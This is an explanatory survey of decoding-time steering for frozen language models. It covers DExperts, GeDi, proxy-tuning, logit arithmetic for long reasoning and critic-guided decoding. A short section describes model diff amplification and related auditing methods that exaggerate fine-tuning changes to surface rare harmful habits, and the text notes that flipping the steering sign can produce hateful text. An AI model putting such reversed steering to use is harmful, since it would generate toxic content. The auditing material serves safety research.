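# Expert logit arithmetic, critic-guided decoding and value-based prefix scoring compared

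## Steering a frozen language model while it generates

Decoding-time steering controls the text a language model produces without changing the model's weights. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A steering method changes these probabilities based on the kind of text each token would probably lead to, and the next token comes from the changed distribution. Researchers have used the technique to make text less toxic, keep it on a given topic, make its sentiment positive or negative, and bring a chat model's answers closer to what people prefer.

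The *base model* generates the text and stays frozen throughout. A second component, the guide, steers its output. The guide may be a pair of small language models, one tuned on good examples and one on bad, a critic trained by reinforcement learning, or a scorer that predicts from an unfinished text how the finished one will turn out.

### From logits to a sampled token

At each step the base model takes in the *prefix*, meaning the prompt plus the part of the response written so far, and outputs one unnormalised score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

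$$p(v \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Here $s$ is the prefix and $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the softmax. Adding $c$ to one token's logit multiplies its odds against each other token by $\exp(c)$, so adding to logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and renormalizing.

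*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that softmax never outputs an exact zero, so even absurd continuations keep some probability. Sampling tokens from the full distribution therefore works badly. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, wrote incoherent text this way. They blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together receive too much probability. Searching for the most probable continuation instead produces bland text that falls into loops.

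The usual remedy is to cut off the tail before sampling. *Top-k sampling* keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. *Nucleus sampling*, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, often 0.9. A fixed k fits some prefixes poorly because the number of reasonable next tokens can range from one or two to hundreds, while the nucleus changes size with the prefix. Many systems also divide all the logits by a number called the *temperature* before the softmax. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens.

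### The shared reweighting rule

The methods built on all three guides fit one template:

$$\tilde p(v \mid s) \;\propto\; p(v \mid s)\; w(v, s)^{\alpha}$$

Steering multiplies each candidate token's base probability by $w^\alpha$, where $w$ is the token's weight, then rescales the results to sum to one. The exponent $\alpha$ is the *steering strength*, and setting it to zero leaves the base model unchanged. Equivalently, the rule adds $\alpha \log w$ to each token's logit.

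Suppose the prefix is "The film was", the goal is a positive review, and only three tokens are in play. With invented numbers:

| Token | Base probability | Weight | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| great | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| long | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The methods differ in where the template's weights come from. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) divides the probability that an *expert* gives the token by the probability that an *anti-expert* gives it. The expert is a language model tuned on text with the wanted attribute, and the anti-expert is one tuned on text with the unwanted attribute. CriticControl, introduced in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022), trains a critic to estimate how well the text will turn out and uses the ratio of its estimate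 after the token to its estimate before. Other methods use a *prefix scorer*, which learns to predict the outcome by supervised or similar training. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) weights each token by the predicted chance that the finished text will have the attribute, and *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the exponential of a predicted reward. Reward-augmented decoding, or RAD (Deng and Raffel, 2023), also uses a prefix scorer, which the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as a unidirectional reward model, one that reads only from left to right, which rescores tokens during generation.

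Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the rule for reward-guided decoders as the base model's probability multiplied by the exponential of a weighted score. They observe that the methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate that score.

In practice a method reweights only a *candidate set*, the few tokens that the base model ranks highest. Liu and colleagues remove the base model's low-probability tokens before applying the experts, so the experts cannot bring an implausible token back. Other methods restrict the set mostly for speed, since scoring every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of computation. Yang and Klein score the top 200 candidates, Kim and colleagues score the top 10, and *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) scores the top k. No guide can promote a token from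 outside the set, however well that token would serve the goal.

### Why leave the weights alone

The obvious alternative to steering is to fine-tune the base model. Chittepu and colleagues stress that this is costly and may have to be repeated for each new application, group of users or set of safety requirements. A steering method leaves the base model unchanged and trains at most a guide, which can be much smaller.

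Steering strength is also easier to adjust. A developer can change $\alpha$ between requests, whereas training fixes the trade-off in an ordinary fine-tuned model. Some developers cannot change the weights, which *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) gives as a reason for working at inference time.

One guide may serve several base models. FUDGE requires only the base model's output logits, and Yang and Klein point out that a user can swap in a larger base model as long as it uses the same tokenizer as the guide. Liu and colleagues applied experts built on GPT-2 to GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's API, which exposed only the 100 highest log-probabilities at each step. A shared tokenizer does not guarantee that a guide will work as well on a model it was not built for, so this has to be tested.

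The drawback of steering is the extra computation for each token, which *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the trade-off for fine-grained control without parameter updates. This computation recurs with every response, whereas a developer fine-tunes a model only once.

An older method, PPLM, shows how much steering can slow generation. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) paired GPT-2 with very small attribute models, either a list of topic words or a single-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute. PPLM changes the base model's hidden states instead of its output probabilities. For each token, it runs the model, computes the gradient that would make the attribute more probable, and shifts the stored key and value vectors (the transformer's working record of the prefix) in that direction. It repeats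 the shift 3 to 10 times, then runs the model again for new logits. To keep the text fluent, it penalizes departures from the original distribution and blends the final distribution with the original. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured 14 seconds per generation for PPLM against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Unlike reweighting, PPLM also needs access to the model's internals. Work on gradients continues, although *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) finds that relatively few methods have successfully used reward-model gradients to align large language models.

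### Reward, value and drift

A *reward* is a number measuring how well a finished text meets the goal. It can be a classifier's probability that a review is positive or the output of a model trained on human preferences. In one experiment, Mudgal and colleagues use the logarithm of the response's length.

The difficulty for steering is timing. The reward exists only once the text is complete, and the method has to choose among tokens long before. The *value function* fills the gap. For a prefix $s$ it is the expected reward of the finished text when a given policy, meaning a rule for choosing tokens, writes the rest:

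$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid s)}\,[\,r(s, y)\,]$$

In this formula, the policy is the base model $p$, and $y$ is the remainder of the text. In the film review example, the reward is 1 for a positive review and 0 for any other. If the base model completes "The film was" as a positive review 40% of the time, the value of that prefix is 0.40. If the values after adding "dull", "great" and "long" are 0.20, 0.80 and 0.30, dividing each by 0.40 gives the weights in the table. The value of a prefix depends on the policy, which is the model that completes the text.

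Pushing for reward pulls the output away from what the base model would have written. *KL divergence* measures how far:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

The drift is zero when the steered distribution $\pi$ equals the base distribution $p$, and it grows as $\pi$ favours text that is improbable under the base model. For the single choice in the table, the drift is about 0.20 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.63 at $\alpha = 2$ (in natural logarithms). If the base model generates everything after that token, the expected reward is 0.40 without steering, 0.58 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.71 at $\alpha = 2$. Going from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 2$ therefore adds more than twice as much drift as going from no steering to $\alpha = 1$, but raises the expected reward by less.

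Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain why researchers want the divergence small: it implies that the steered model largely keeps the base model's capabilities. Hence the custom of plotting reward against KL divergence, where the better method earns more reward for the same drift. Many alignment methods aim at a single objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and its solution for whole responses has a closed form:

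$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

This applies the reweighting template to complete responses to a prompt $x$ instead of tokens. Applying it exactly to single tokens would require summing over every possible continuation, as Chittepu and colleagues note, so token-level reward-guided methods use tractable approximations.

The simplest way to use a reward is *best-of-K*, which samples K complete responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no value function, but it requires K times as much generation. Raising K increases both the reward and the drift from the base model, measured as KL divergence. Researchers commonly reported this divergence as $\log K - (K-1)/K$, but Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula gives only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better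 than the other. Its divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84 at K = 16 and keeps growing with K. The formula is close when each output is so improbable that the same one is rarely sampled twice.

Best-of-K also has a ceiling on its *win rate*, the probability that a steered response earns a higher reward than a base-model response to the same prompt. Beirami and colleagues put the ceiling at K/(K+1), which is 80% for four samples. A win rate doesn't measure how much higher the reward is, and it is only as reliable as the reward used to compare the responses.

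### How experiments measure success

Much of the testing on toxicity is based on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues took from English web text. The model generates 25 short continuations of each prompt, and Perspective API, an automated scorer, rates each one between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment". *Average maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or higher.

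Both measures describe bad cases, and readers can easily misread them. If 3% of continuations were toxic, independently and at the same rate for every prompt, the toxicity probability over 25 continuations would be 53%. Both figures also rise with the number of continuations, so the same model looks less toxic when scored on 10 samples per prompt than on 25.

The scorer is less reliable than its wide use suggests. Gehman and colleagues compared it with their own judgments on 100 GPT-2 outputs and found 80% agreement, and they cite evidence that toxicity detectors overrate text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. Its scores also change over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the original prompts in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic ones, compared with 21,744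 in the published scores. For one detoxification method, the average maximum toxicity of the same continuations fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on rescoring. Toxicity scores from papers of different years are therefore not comparable unless someone rescores the text. Jigsaw will keep the service active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and rescoring will not be possible after that.

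Gibberish can easily score low on toxicity, so papers also report fluency. *Perplexity*, a measure of fluency, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under a reference language model. A perplexity of 30 means that the text was, on average, as surprising as a uniform choice among 30 tokens. Papers treat lower as better, but the number depends on the reference model. Liu and colleagues use GPT-2 XL, while Yang and Klein use the original GPT for their poetry task. Very low perplexity is also a symptom of repetition, so Holtzman and colleagues argue that the perplexity of generated text should be close to that of human writing, rather than as low as possible. Even human writing can have high perplexity. Yang and Klein measured 333.8 for the closing lines of Shakespeare's sonnets, compared with 44.3 for unsteered GPT-2.

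*Distinct n-grams*, abbreviated as Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3, measure repetition by counting the different single words, pairs and triples in the output and dividing by its length. Liu and colleagues count over the 25 continuations of one prompt, while Yang and Klein count over all samples together. Longer pools of text repeat more words, so the same model can get different scores under the two methods.

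## Adding expert logits and subtracting anti-expert logits

DExperts weights each token by comparing two language models that differ mainly in their tuning data. If a model tuned on toxic comments gives a word a much higher probability than a model tuned on non-toxic ones, the word is a sign of toxicity, even if it looks harmless by itself. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", after which the toxic model gives "her" a higher probability than "his", a difference that a list of banned words would miss.

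### The algorithm

A developer first fine-tunes two copies of a small model, one on each kind of text. Generation then repeats four steps for every token:

1. Run the base model, the expert and the anti-expert on the same prefix to get three sets of logits, $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$.
2. Choose the candidate set from the base model's distribution alone, by top-k or nucleus sampling, and set every other token's base logit to minus infinity. Call the result $z'$.
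3. Add $\alpha$ times the difference between the expert's and the anti-expert's logits.
4. Apply softmax and sample from the result, with no further truncation.

As a formula:

$$\tilde p(\cdot \mid s) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(z' + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

For tokens in the candidate set, this is the same as weighting by the probability ratio:

$$\tilde p(v \mid s) \;\propto\; p(v \mid s)\left(\frac{p^{+}(v \mid s)}{p^{-}(v \mid s)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

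Truncation comes first because the ratio is least trustworthy where both probabilities are tiny. Two small models can easily differ by a factor of 200 on a token that neither has often seen in such a place, and $\alpha = 2$ squares that factor. Here is the example prompt with invented numbers, $\alpha = 2$ and a nucleus threshold of 0.9:

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | Steered, no truncation | Steered, truncated first |
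|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 0.4500 | 0.500 | 0.25000 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| her | 0.4000 | 0.250 | 0.50000 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.1499 | 0.248 | 0.24999 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Tuesday | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 200 | 0.66 | 0 |

Without truncation, "Tuesday" has a probability of two thirds, although the base model assigned it one in ten thousand. Truncating after the addition would not help, because "Tuesday" is by then the most probable token.

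### Data, model size and steering strength

For the toxicity experiments, Liu and colleagues tuned GPT-2 models on online comments from a Kaggle competition run by Jigsaw. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators marked it so, counted it as non-toxic if none did, and left out the rest. This gave about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments. The sentiment experiments used just under 5,000 movie reviews for each of positive and negative sentiment, and tuning took at most about three minutes per model on one GPU.

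The non-toxic expert is included because it models the same kind of writing as the anti-expert, even though the base model already writes mostly non-toxic text. Both models have learned the slang and topics of online comments, so these largely cancel in the ratio and toxicity remains. The expert is a poor detoxifier when it generates text alone, as the second row below shows. All rows use 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each. The base model, GPT-2 Large, is unguided in the first row and is not used in the second.

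| Setup | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no guide | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert generating alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| Base model with anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| Base model with Small pair | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| Base model with Medium pair | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 |
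| Base model with Large pair | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

The Small expert and anti-expert, with 124 million parameters each, reduced toxicity slightly more than the Large pair, with 774 million each. The larger pairs kept the text more fluent, but going from Medium to Large made almost no difference. For detoxification, at least, the expert and anti-expert don't need to match the base model in size.

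The expert and anti-expert don't need much data either. Liu and colleagues retrained the Large pair on smaller samples, down to 40,960 tokens per model. That is about 650 comments, or less than 0.4% of the toxic data, and tuning takes about three minutes. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, this pair reduced toxicity to roughly the level of GeDi, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, though more data still helped. The result matters most for someone with a special definition of harmful language, who could collect a few hundred examples by hand but not 160,000.

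Liu and colleagues chose the steering strength $\alpha$ by judgement. They used 2.0 for toxicity after examining how much each value reduced fluency, and 3.2 for sentiment, beyond which further losses of fluency brought smaller gains in sentiment. Setting $\alpha$ to −3.2 makes the same expert and anti-expert steer toward negative text. Reversing the sign also works for toxicity, and they acknowledge that someone could use the method to generate hateful text.

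### Steering with an anti-expert alone

A developer who has only examples of bad text can let the base model stand in for the expert. Substituting $z^+ = z$ gives:

$$\tilde p(\cdot \mid s) = \operatorname{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\,z^{-}\big)$$

As the table shows, this version removes much of the toxicity but has the worst perplexity and the most repetition. Liu and colleagues attribute these problems to a less effective contrast. The base model was trained on general web text and the anti-expert on comments, so the subtraction probably penalizes anything that sounds like a comment, whether toxic or not.

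On sentiment, the anti-expert alone does much worse than the expert and anti-expert together. Liu and colleagues collected "negative prompts", for which all 25 of GPT-2's own continuations were negative, and tried to steer them toward positive text. The Large pair made 36.4% of continuations positive, while a negative anti-expert alone managed 4.4%. On neutral prompts, which GPT-2 continues positively half the time, the figures were 94.5% and 60.7%. Text can become less negative without becoming positive, by turning neutral or changing the subject. Weaker steering may also account for part of the gap, because the anti-expert alone ran at $\alpha = 2.0$ and the pair at 3.2.

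On negative prompts, the positive expert used alone did better than the pair, at 43.8%, but its perplexity was 64, compared with 46 for the pair. Liu and colleagues observe that the expert alone tended to turn every text toward movies. Steering a general model with the pair keeps more of the original subject.

### GeDi: from two predictions to a class probability

GeDi, which Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, developed at Salesforce, also contrasts two predictions about the next token. Both come from one *class-conditional* language model, which reads a control code such as "positive" or "negative" before the text and predicts accordingly. GeDi runs it once with the wanted code $c$ and once with the unwanted code $\bar c$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text so far, including a candidate token, belongs to the wanted class:

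$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{a/t}}{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{a/t} + P(\bar c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid \bar c)^{a/t}}$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text up to and including the candidate, and $a$ is a learned scale. Dividing by the length $t$ makes the result more robust for texts of different lengths. GeDi multiplies the base model's probability by this class probability raised to a power $\omega$ greater than 1. The two runs score every token in the vocabulary, whereas an ordinary left-to-right classifier would need a separate run for each candidate.

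DExperts uses the ratio for the next token directly, while GeDi accumulates evidence from the whole text and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the text so far is 99 times as likely under the wanted code, with equal priors and no length correction. One candidate is four times as likely under the unwanted code, and another is four times as likely under the wanted one. GeDi's class probabilities for the two are nearly equal, at 0.961 and 0.997. DExperts with $\alpha = 1$ would weight the second candidate 16 times as heavily as the first, regardless of the earlier text. Raising GeDi's probabilities to a large power restores some of the contrast. With an exponent of $\omega = 30$, which Liu and colleagues used on the recommendation of GeDi's developers, the second candidate gets about three times the weight of the first.

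GeDi steers only weakly once a text clearly belongs to the wanted class, while DExperts keeps steering at the same strength. Liu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that directly combining the models' predictions steers better than using them to estimate a class probability.

The two methods also discard different tokens. DExperts drops tokens that have low probability under the base model. GeDi's optional filter drops tokens with a low class probability, as long as the remaining tokens hold enough of the steered probability. The filter keeps any token whose class probability is above a set threshold.

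Krause and colleagues found the same benefit from contrast that motivates the non-toxic expert. When their class-conditional model, tuned on movie reviews, generated text directly, it tended to turn unrelated prompts into movie reviews. When they used it only to guide GPT-2 XL, it controlled sentiment on many other topics, because a word like "cinematic" is about equally likely under both codes, so its probabilities cancel out. They also added a classification loss to the usual language-modelling loss during tuning, which made the guide a better classifier but raised its perplexity. DExperts tunes its models with only the language-modelling loss.

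### Proxy-tuning: transferring the effect of fine-tuning

Three years after DExperts, its first author, Alisa Liu, applied the formula to a larger goal. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, take a small pretrained model as the anti-expert and a tuned version of the same model as the expert. The anti-expert no longer represents bad text. It's simply the small model before tuning, so the difference between the two captures what tuning changed, and *proxy-tuning* adds that change to a larger untuned model:

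$$\tilde p(\cdot \mid s) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(z + z^{+} - z^{-}\big)$$

The terms can also be grouped as $z^{+} + (z - z^{-})$. The small tuned model then supplies the starting logits, and the difference between the logits of a large and a small pretrained model adds the benefit of scale. Liu, Han and colleagues note that this resembles *contrastive decoding*, an earlier method that subtracts a small model's predictions from a large one's.

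Their main test used Meta's Llama 2 models, with the 7-billion-parameter chat model as expert and the untuned 7B model as anti-expert. Proxy-tuning closed 88% of the average gap between the untuned 70B model and Meta's own 70B chat model. The individual scores, in percent, vary a good deal more than the average suggests:

| Test | Untuned 70B | Tuned 7B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Tuned 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
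| Following instructions (AlpacaFarm win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM accuracy) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic responses (ToxiGen, lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (TruthfulQA) | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, informative and true (TruthfulQA) | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On arithmetic, proxy-tuning closed only about 53% of the gap. The tuned 7B model alone accounts for most of the improvement on AlpacaFarm and all of it on ToxiGen. A fairer measure is how much the large model adds to the small expert, which is between 3 and 9 points on the tests other than ToxiGen. On the last test, proxy-tuning beat direct tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that decoding-time methods may preserve knowledge that changing the weights can damage.

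Proxy-tuning was less effective for programming. Each model had ten attempts per problem on DS-1000, a set of Python tasks. With a 7B code model as expert, the proxy-tuned 70B model solved 50.6% of the problems. The 7B expert alone solved 53.6%, and a directly tuned 70B model solved 67.6%. Proxy-tuning therefore took more computation than running the expert alone and did slightly worse. Liu, Han and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialized in a domain.

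"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" also examines which tokens proxy-tuning changes most. In solutions to arithmetic problems, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right, where it writes the result. This fits the paper's argument that instruction tuning mostly affects reasoning and style, and adds little knowledge.

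The proxy-tuning formula has no truncation step, so it can produce tokens that the base model almost never would. When Liu, Han and colleagues used an expert tuned on GSM solutions, which mark the final answer with four hash signs, more than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned outputs followed that format. Truncating to the base model's most likely tokens could have blocked it. DExperts avoids the risk of admitting unlikely tokens, but there is reason to accept that risk when the goal is to introduce a new format.

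The main experiments fix $\alpha$ at 1, but a separate test on TruthfulQA varied it from 0.2 to 2.0. Truthfulness kept rising as $\alpha$ increased, while the share of informative answers peaked at $\alpha = 0.4$. Liu, Han and colleagues think stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often.

### Long reasoning from a small model

Toxicity and sentiment often depend on a few words. Reasoning is a harder test, because the model has to keep checking and revising its work over thousands of tokens. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer that behaviour to Qwen2.5-32B, a model not specially trained for long reasoning. They took the difference between the logits of a 1.5B reasoning model and those of the 1.5B model it came from, and added it to the larger model's logits at $\alpha = 1$. In their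 illustration, this changes the most probable next word from "Now" or "We" to "Wait", and the model begins to check its own work.

The large model's average score on six tests in mathematics, science and programming rose from 35.0 to 42.5, while the small reasoning model alone scored 33.1. A 32B model fully trained in long reasoning scored 60.2, so the method closed about 30% of the gap to that model. On one of the tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the steered 32B model scored 19.2, barely above the small model's 18.8. Zhang and colleagues also describe failures in which the steered model invented contradictions or could not recover from a wrong assumption, so getting a model to write "Wait" more often evidently does not ensure that it corrects its reasoning.

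Zhang and colleagues improved the guide by training it on pairs of answers in which one model, large or small, was right and the other was wrong. The average rose slightly, to 43.5, but the programming score fell from 54.1 to 52.4, which they attribute to the training pairs all being mathematical. A guide tailored to one base model and one subject loses some of the reusability that makes the method attractive.

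*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) uses the difference between a large model and an untuned small one during the small model's training, usually with a weight of 0.8. According to the paper, too large a weight can make the small model absorb the large model's noise and learn less from the training data. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to flow models that generate images. Recent papers also still use the older methods for comparison. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) includes DExperts among its baselines, and *CoSteer* (2025) tests proxy-tuning on personalized writing.

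### Exaggerating a model's changes to find its faults

Safety researchers use the same arithmetic for auditing. Fine-tuning may give a model a harmful habit that appears too rarely for ordinary testing to catch. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* proposes exaggerating whatever the tuning changed:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

This is the anti-expert-only formula, with the tuned model as the base and the untuned model as the anti-expert. The aim is now to make bad behaviour common enough to study. *Diff Mining* (2026), which uses logit differences to identify what a model was fine-tuned for, cites a section on the technique in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

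*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steers in the opposite direction, away from the tuned model, to bring back failures that tuning suppressed. It also points out that the log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with $\alpha$, at a rate that depends on how far apart the two models are. The same $\alpha$ can therefore have a small effect with one pair of models and a large one with another. This applies to DExperts too, so its $\alpha$ values of 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment do not show that Liu and colleagues steered sentiment harder. KL divergence from the base model gives a measure that is comparable across pairs.

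### Access to logits and a shared vocabulary

Logit arithmetic needs the base model's score for each candidate token, but the candidates don't have to cover the whole vocabulary. The API for GPT-3 Ada exposed log-probabilities for only 100 tokens, so those became the candidate set. Log-probabilities work as well as logits here because the two differ by a constant. Steering Ada with the Large GPT-2 expert and anti-expert reduced its toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same level as on GPT-2.

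GPT-3.5 was harder because OpenAI's API returned only five log-probabilities and could not continue a partly written response. Liu, Han and colleagues therefore tested it only on multiple-choice questions about recent news, with one answer letter to predict. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, a small gain even though conditions were favourable, since they had trained the expert on articles retrieved for those questions.

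The method also needs guide models. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) criticizes DExperts, GeDi and FUDGE for depending on auxiliary models that must be trained, and replaces those models with a table of token scores computed from labelled text. Proxy-tuning can often avoid this training by using public tuned models, but it still has to run both guides for every token.

All the models must also share a vocabulary, because adding logits makes sense only if each position refers to the same token. This usually restricts a developer to guides from the base model's family. Zhang and colleagues avoided this restriction by matching each token to the one with the most similar spelling in the other vocabulary. Their Qwen guide raised the scores of models from three other families on a mathematics test, in one case by 25.9 percentage points.

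Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, avoid matching tokens. Their method, ByteSampler, finds the token sequences that fit the text so far and adds up their probabilities for each possible next byte, a small unit of stored text. Every model then predicts over the same set of bytes, whatever its tokenizer, though generating byte by byte is slower. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with the difference between the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, which is from another model family. Accuracy on GSM8K, the arithmetic test that proxy-tuning also used, rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, although the tuned 1B model scored only 51.9% alone. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the steered model's win rate rose from 0.9% to 33.5%, the same as the tuned 1B model's.

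## Critic-guided decoding

CriticControl trains a critic on the base model's own texts. The base model writes many complete texts, a reward model scores each one, and the critic learns to predict the score from an unfinished text. An expert and an anti-expert learn instead from collections of good and bad text, and neither learns how the base model's texts usually turn out.

The name comes from *actor-critic* reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. Here the actor is the language model, each action is a token, and the state is the prefix. Actor-critic methods normally train both parts, but Kim and colleagues freeze the actor and train only the critic. This saves the computation of fine-tuning the language model and avoids the noisy gradients that they say can make its training unstable.

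Some researchers use the word "critic" more loosely. *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation* (Lango and Dusek, 2023) trains its critic on synthetic negative examples and the base model's training data.

### Training the critic

In each training episode, the base model completes a prompt, and the reward model returns the probability that the finished text has the desired attribute. The reward is zero for every token before the last, so the critic has to learn from many texts which early tokens tend to lead to a high final reward.

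It learns from the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between its estimate before a token and what it knows one token later:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$s_t$ is the prefix before token $t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the prefix including it, and $r_t$ is the reward for that token. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, which Kim and colleagues set to 0.99, makes a reward worth 1% less for each token of delay. No text follows the last token, so the error there is the reward minus the critic's final estimate.

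In the film review example, the value of "The film was" is 0.40. Ignoring the discount, the error is +0.40 if the next token is "great", −0.20 if it is "dull" and −0.10 if it is "long". Weighted by the base probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, these errors average to zero, as they must when the values are correct. If the average is positive, the critic's estimate for the prefix is too low, and if it is negative, the estimate is too high.

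One-step errors pass information back slowly, because the first text teaches the critic only about the last prefix. *Generalised advantage estimation* speeds this up by adding later errors with shrinking weights. Kim and colleagues train the critic to minimize the square of this sum at every position in a text of $n$ tokens:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\sum_{i=0}^{n-t}(\gamma\lambda)^i\,\delta_{t+i}\right)^2$$

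The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much weight the sum gives to later errors. At $\lambda = 0$, the sum contains only the next error. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the discounted final reward minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic learns directly from outcomes. Outcomes are noisy because a poor opening sometimes leads to a good text by luck, while the critic's estimates vary less but may be wrong.

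Kim and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.95$. The last error is the only one that contains the actual reward. With this $\lambda$, its weight in the estimate for the first token is about 0.31 in a 20-token text and below 0.01 in an 80-token text, so early estimates in long texts depend almost entirely on later estimates. *Start Classifying* (2026) gives the same inner sum as the *advantage* in PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for tuning language models. PPO uses this sum to update the language model, while CriticControl uses it only to train the critic.

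During training, the base model samples at a temperature of 2, so the critic sees more varied texts. At this temperature, a token that was 100 times as likely as another becomes 10 times as likely. The drawback is that the critic learns values for more random sampling than Kim and colleagues use for generation. The critic also learns from unsteered text but later scores steered text. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) counts CriticControl among value-guided methods and argues that a distributional gap limits earlier methods of this kind.

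The three experiments used these settings:

| Task | Base model | Reward model | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, 80 tokens | GPT-2, four sizes | BART-Large-MNLI, scoring relevance to a named topic | Greedy, with a repetition penalty |
| Positive sentiment | GPT-2 Medium tuned on film reviews | DistilBERT classifier tuned on film reviews | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
| Low toxicity, 20 tokens | GPT-2 Large | BERT classifier trained on Jigsaw comments | Top-k, k = 10 |

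A single critic handles all seven topics: computers, space, the military, law, politics, science and religion. It receives one of them at random in each training episode.

### Reweighting the ten likeliest tokens

To generate text, CriticControl takes the base model's ten most probable next tokens and multiplies the probability of each by a ratio of values:

$$\tilde p(v \mid s) \;\propto\; p(v \mid s)\,\frac{V(s \oplus v)}{V(s)}$$

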